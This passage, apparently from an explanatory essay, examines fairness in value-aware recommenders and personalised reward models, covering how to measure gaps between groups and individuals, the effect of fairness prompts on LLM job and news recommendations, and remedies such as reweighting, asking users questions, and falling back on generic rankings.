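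An evaluator who knows how often the proxy is wrong for each group can estimate the true group averages from the averages of the groups as the proxy labels them. This fails if the proxy's errors are related to how well the system serves people. For example, a proxy based on viewing habits may recognise religious users who watch religious videos and miss those whose feeds never show them any. Using a proxy is also a form of attribute inference, so the audit creates private information that users may have wanted to protect.

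A trusted third party could hold the group data instead. The platform would send it alignment scores labelled with codes, and users or a public body would supply the traits under the same codes. The third party would match the two and return only group averages. This would keep the traits away from the platform, but it wouldn't correct for people who refuse to take part, and matching mistakes would put some users in the wrong group, as a proxy does. The third party would also be a new target for hackers.

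Averages for very small groups can still expose individuals, so the third party might add noise to meet a differential privacy limit. Alignment runs from −1 to 1, so one person can change the average of 100 people by at most 0.02. With a privacy budget of 1, a standard method would add an average error of about 0.02, which is small compared with a loss of 0.07. For a group of ten, the average error would be 0.2, much larger than the loss.

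An evaluator without group data can still measure inequality between individuals. Rampisela and colleagues found that no individual measure consistently ranked systems in the same order as a group measure, although in all three datasets the same system scored as fairest on the Gini index for both individuals and intersectional groups. Individual scores can show that some users are badly served, but not whether those users share a religion, an age group or a set of values.

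## What group comparisons have found and what reduces the gaps

The comparison closest to value-aware ranking is between two clusters of readers in the Delft book study. Reviews by readers in one cluster emphasised benevolence well above independence, while in the other cluster independence came first and benevolence third. Using value profiles raised value alignment in all four recommenders for some readers and lowered it in all four for others. Doting checked whether either cluster was more common in these two groups. The benevolence cluster made up 48.2% of all readers, 46.4% of those whose alignment always rose and 47.0% of those whose alignment always fell. Neither group's share differed significantly from the overall 48.2%.

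This comparison covers only the roughly 12% of readers who always gained or always lost, so one cluster could have gained more on average without being more common in either group.

Doting also found that readers who scored high on power more often lost alignment when the recommenders used their profiles, while those who scored high on novelty, pleasure or universalism tended to gain. It mentions this when discussing the results but doesn't give the size of the difference. It suggests that power may be hard to infer from reviews, which is consistent with what the developers of the word dictionary found: its power scores didn't match questionnaire answers. If the power scores are mostly noise, the lost alignment is weak evidence about whether these readers got books that suited their real values.

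Value profiles also changed who got unfamiliar books, meaning books from genres unlike those a reader had read before. When profiles were added to SASRec, the correlation between readers' benevolence scores and the unfamiliarity of their recommendations went from −0.19 to −0.38. The correlation for novelty scores went from 0.05 to 0.19. Readers who value novelty may well want less familiar books, but there is no obvious reason why people who care about others should get more familiar ones.

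These findings all rely on values inferred from reviews in one domain. Goodreads users are also unusually keen readers, and Doting cites research showing that keen readers value independence, universalism and benevolence more than the general population does. Studies of the general population found three or four clusters rather than two.

### Groups and individuals in ordinary recommenders

Research on ordinary recommenders has mostly compared demographic groups. In *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (2018), Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues examined how the effectiveness of recommendations differs between these groups. Later work often defines group fairness as similar effectiveness for each group.

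Rampisela and colleagues asked whether a system that is fair to groups in this sense is also fair to individuals. They used four language models to recommend films, jobs and music artists, giving each model a user's recent history and sometimes three personal traits. The table shows results for one model, GLM-4-9B, without the traits. A Gini index of 0 means everyone's recommendations were equally relevant.

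| Recommendations | Test users | Groups | Average NDCG | Gini between groups | Gini between individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 620 | 12 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Music artists | 16,611 | 29 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Jobs | 523 | 36 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

For films and music, the groups look fairly equal, but individuals within them fare very differently. No matter how the researchers grouped people, inequality within groups was almost as large as inequality among all individuals.

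The job results are less informative. Only about 5% of job seekers, or 28 people, had a relevant job among their ten recommendations. With 28 successes across 36 groups, some groups were bound to have none. The index also measures only how unequal the groups are, not which did worse.

Giving the models information about users' traits made little difference in most of these tests. The main exception was Ministral-8B, which made worse music recommendations when given users' gender, age and country. Its NDCG fell from 0.31 to 0.21, and the Gini index between groups rose from 0.29 to 0.36.

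### Hints about age and gender, and prompts that ask for fairness

People often reveal traits such as gender or age without stating them. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) tested how these indirect hints affect job and news recommendations. They gave three language models the histories of 300 users per dataset and asked each model for five recommendations per user. The neutral prompt referred to "this user". Other versions used a pronoun (her, him or them) or a role that suggests an age, such as "a college student" or "a senior citizen". Each user's history stayed the same, so any change in the recommendations came from the hint.

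For each hint, the researchers used the Jaccard index to measure the average overlap between the new list and the neutral one. The gap is the highest average minus the lowest. They then tried three fairness prompts. In one, they called the model an "unbiased" recommender that doesn't discriminate. In another, they told it to reflect on possible biases and be fair to every group. In the last, they named the trait it should not be biased about. The table shows the gaps for jobs.

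| Hint and model | No fairness prompt | "Unbiased" role | General instruction | Instruction naming the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, Gemma 2 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Age, Llama 3.1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Age, Mistral | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gender, Gemma 2 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Gender, Llama 3.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Gender, Mistral | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

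Hints about age had much larger effects than pronouns, and the prompts mostly reduced the age effects. The largest reduction in the gap was 72%, for Llama with the general instruction. The paper's headline figure of 74% comes from the same test but uses the standard deviation across groups. The results for gender were mixed. All three prompts nearly tripled Gemma's small gap, and the "unbiased" role widened the gap in every model.

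A smaller gap in overlap doesn't mean the groups got equally useful recommendations. Rotar and colleagues also scored how closely the recommended jobs matched ones the users had applied for. Without a fairness prompt, Llama's scores for the four age-related roles ranged from 0.406 to 0.419, a gap of 0.013. The gap was at least 0.022 with each of the three fairness prompts. Mistral's lowest score was 0.324, for "a parent of young children", compared with 0.396 for "a working professional". The gap between its highest and lowest scores stayed above 0.06 with every prompt. These differences are small and come from 300 users, but they provide no evidence that the prompts made the recommendations more equally useful.

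The prompts can also make recommendations worse for everyone. The general instruction lowered Llama's score on news from 0.61 to 0.46 even when the prompt contained no hint about the user, although Rotar and colleagues describe effectiveness as comparable overall.

Prompts meant to reduce bias can also overcorrect. When an instruction to avoid gender bias was added to a prompt that used "her", the model's news recommendations contained far more words referring to women and more stories about women's achievements and women's sport. The same instruction hardly changed the lists for "him" and "them".

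The near-zero gaps for age in the news tests are misleading. Every age-related role changed almost the entire list, so all the roles had equally little overlap with the neutral version.

These results matter most for written profiles, which easily contain such hints. Someone who writes "since I retired, I want more about local history" hints at their age as well as stating an interest. A designer could test whether the hint affects the ranking by deleting "since I retired" and comparing the two rankings. Value weights avoid this problem because the ranking formula never receives the sentence.

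### Whether reward models fail people with unusual preferences

Researchers can also study who gets left out using personalised reward models, which predict the chatbot answer a user will prefer. Much of this evidence comes from PRISM, the dataset of 1,500 people's conversations with language models. According to *PEARL* (2026), it is the only public dataset in which each person rates several models' answers to the same prompt on a numerical scale and also fills in a survey about their preferences.

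In *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model predicted new PRISM users' choices with an average accuracy of 64.9%. Accuracy was 53.2% for the half of users it predicted worst and 37.9% for the worst tenth, which is well below the 50% expected from guessing.

Bad luck could explain much of the figure for the worst-predicted tenth of users. The researchers identified these users from the same choices they used to score them, and PRISM users had only about six conversations each, half of them used for testing. If a model predicted every user's choices with 65% accuracy and each user had ten test choices, the unluckiest tenth would still score about 37%.

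Cai and colleagues also found that prediction accuracy dropped sharply for the worst-predicted raters of Reddit summaries. Those raters each had well over a thousand test choices, so luck can't explain much of the difference. Some people's choices are harder to predict, either because their preferences are unusual or because they choose inconsistently.

*P-GenRM* (2026) tests more directly whether rare preferences are a disadvantage. Its reward model is a language model that reads three of a user's past choices, writes out what the user seems to want and scores new answers accordingly. The researchers grouped PRISM users into clusters with similar preferences. The largest cluster supplied 930 test choices and the smallest 18. They compared ordinary accuracy with an average that counts every cluster equally, which gives small clusters more influence.

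When every cluster counted equally, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 60.6% for a large model trained on everyone's choices together, but it barely changed for the personalised model (65.3% and 65.2%). This suggests that the pooled model served people with less common preferences worse, and that personalisation removed most of that disadvantage.

The personalised model's accuracy still ranged from 58% to 75% across clusters, with a standard deviation of 4.0 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.7 points for clusters of typical size (105 choices), so the test gives no good evidence that any cluster fared worse than the others. The clusters also came from the method's own way of representing users, and they reflected preferences for qualities such as fluency and factual accuracy more than values in Schwartz's sense.

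Neither comparison shows whether religious users, older people or ethnic minorities are predicted less well. PRISM records these traits, but *Drift* (2025) notes that each person contributed at most 50 instances, which leaves little data for small groups. Shenfeld and colleagues also point out that the data collection prevented prompts from overlapping across users, so a gap between two religious groups could reflect their topics rather than their preferences.

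### Giving badly served users more weight in training

Training normally minimises the average error, so a model can do well by fitting the majority. Reweighting makes errors on badly served users count for more. Cai and colleagues fit the model to a few of each user's choices, measure its loss (error) on the rest, and then weight that user's loss by

weight = σ((user's loss − threshold) / 0.5)

Here σ is the logistic function. In the main version, the threshold is the median loss in each small batch of users. A user whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold gets a weight of 0.73, and a user 0.5 below it gets 0.27, so the badly served user's errors count 2.7 times as much as the other's.

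Reweighting had a small effect. For new users, it raised accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth from 37.2% to 37.9%, and average accuracy from 64.5% to 64.9%. Both gains are about as large as the variation between random splits of the data. With stronger reweighting, where the threshold singled out only the hardest tenth of each batch, average accuracy fell and the worst-predicted users did worse than with a milder setting.

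A good starting point helped more. Cai and colleagues' model starts every new user from shared weights that it has learned to adjust quickly, so it needs only a few choices to move towards that person's preferences. Without this learned starting point, accuracy averaged 63.1% and was 36.1% for the worst-predicted tenth of users.

These tests used chatbot answers and post summaries, but a value-aware recommender such as Doting's version of SASRec could also give more weight during training to readers with low alignment. If those readers' profiles are wrong, as Doting suspects they are for the value of power, the training would push the recommender harder towards the wrong values. Slider-based ranking itself involves no training, although a designer could reweight the training of the model that labels posts.

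### Learning more about the users a system misreads

When a system knows too little about someone, more information can help far more than reweighting. *P-GenRM* reports accuracy on a filtered set of 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers. The model predicted 59.8% of choices correctly with one past choice per user, 64.6% with two, and 72.7% with three. A fourth made no difference. Having only one recorded choice therefore puts a user at a large disadvantage, but a couple of extra questions might remove it.

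In a preliminary test on part of PRISM, users' own statements of how an AI should behave were slightly more useful for predicting their choices than demographic details such as age or religion. OpenAI's o3 predicted 62.4% of choices without personal information, 63.3% with demographic details and 64.2% with the user's statement. Combining the statement with the user's ratings of different qualities and a persona inferred by the model raised this to 66.2%. Asking people what they want is also less intrusive than asking for their age or religion.

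The burden of answering questions falls on the people the system already serves badly. A value-aware recommender could keep this burden small by asking only about values it measures poorly. For example, a book site that measures power poorly could show readers only the six questions about power and wealth from Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, since the original list of ten values, which Doting used, counts wealth as part of power. The experiments above tested predictions about chatbot answers, so they don't show how much asking these questions would improve value alignment.

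Personalised value labels address the separate problem that people see different values in the same post. Epstein and colleagues asked each user 25 questions and used the answers to personalise the labels, which then fit individual readers slightly better, especially Republicans and men. This remedy is the closest to value-aware ranking because it improves the labels that the ranking uses. But the result covers only the labels, so a designer would still need to check whether feeds built from them serve the groups more equally.

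### Falling back on a generic ranking

A system can also stop personalising for people whose preferences it predicts poorly. This works only if the generic model is reasonably good, and on PRISM it often is. In Cai and colleagues' comparison, a single pooled model predicted 64.4% of choices, while earlier personalised methods scored between 61.5% and 64.4%. LoRe, which had beaten a pooled model by ten points in its developers' test, scored 63.0%. The best version of Cai and colleagues' own method scored 65.3%. For users with about six conversations each, going back to the pooled model would have reduced accuracy very little.

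Another option is to rely on similar users. *P-GenRM* tested this with a model that scores each answer several times, using either the user's own past choices or those of people with similar preferences, and then combines the scores.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy on PRISM |
|---|---|
| Pooled model with no personal information | 63.3% |
| Eight similar users only | 57.7% |
| The user's own choices, one score | 65.3% |
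| The user's own choices, 16 scores | 66.7% |
| 16 scores from own choices and eight from similar users | 68.1% |
| 16 scores from each | 64.6% |

Using similar users' choices in place of the person's own worked poorly, and did worse than a generic model. Adding them to the person's own choices helped, but only in moderation. In a timing test on the Chatbot Arena data, the best combination took about 60% longer to run than a single score.

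Some systems accidentally give certain users generic results. In *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, Diaconescu (2026) adjusted a language model's answers by adding up several directions, weighted by each user's preferences. Users whose preferences were weak or cancelled each other out got almost no adjustment. The same could happen in a feed that adds value scores to predicted engagement. A cautious user who sets every slider to 0.25 would get a feed ordered mostly by engagement, while someone with the same priorities who sets them all to 1 would get one that follows their values more closely. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same total size would fix this, but it would also override the choice of users who wanted only a slight change.

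On the invented platform where value profiles lowered alignment for 100 of the 1,000 users, giving those 100 the old ranking would raise their alignment from 0.20 to 0.27, shrink the gap between the groups from 0.15 to 0.08, and raise average alignment from 0.335 to 0.342. Nobody would be worse off than under the old ranking, but the 100 users would still gain nothing from value profiles, which help the other 900.

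The platform would also have to identify the 100 people, and it can't do that reliably from alignment scores if the profiles are wrong. Letting users turn off value-aware ranking avoids this problem, but it helps only those who notice that the feed has got worse and know which setting to change.
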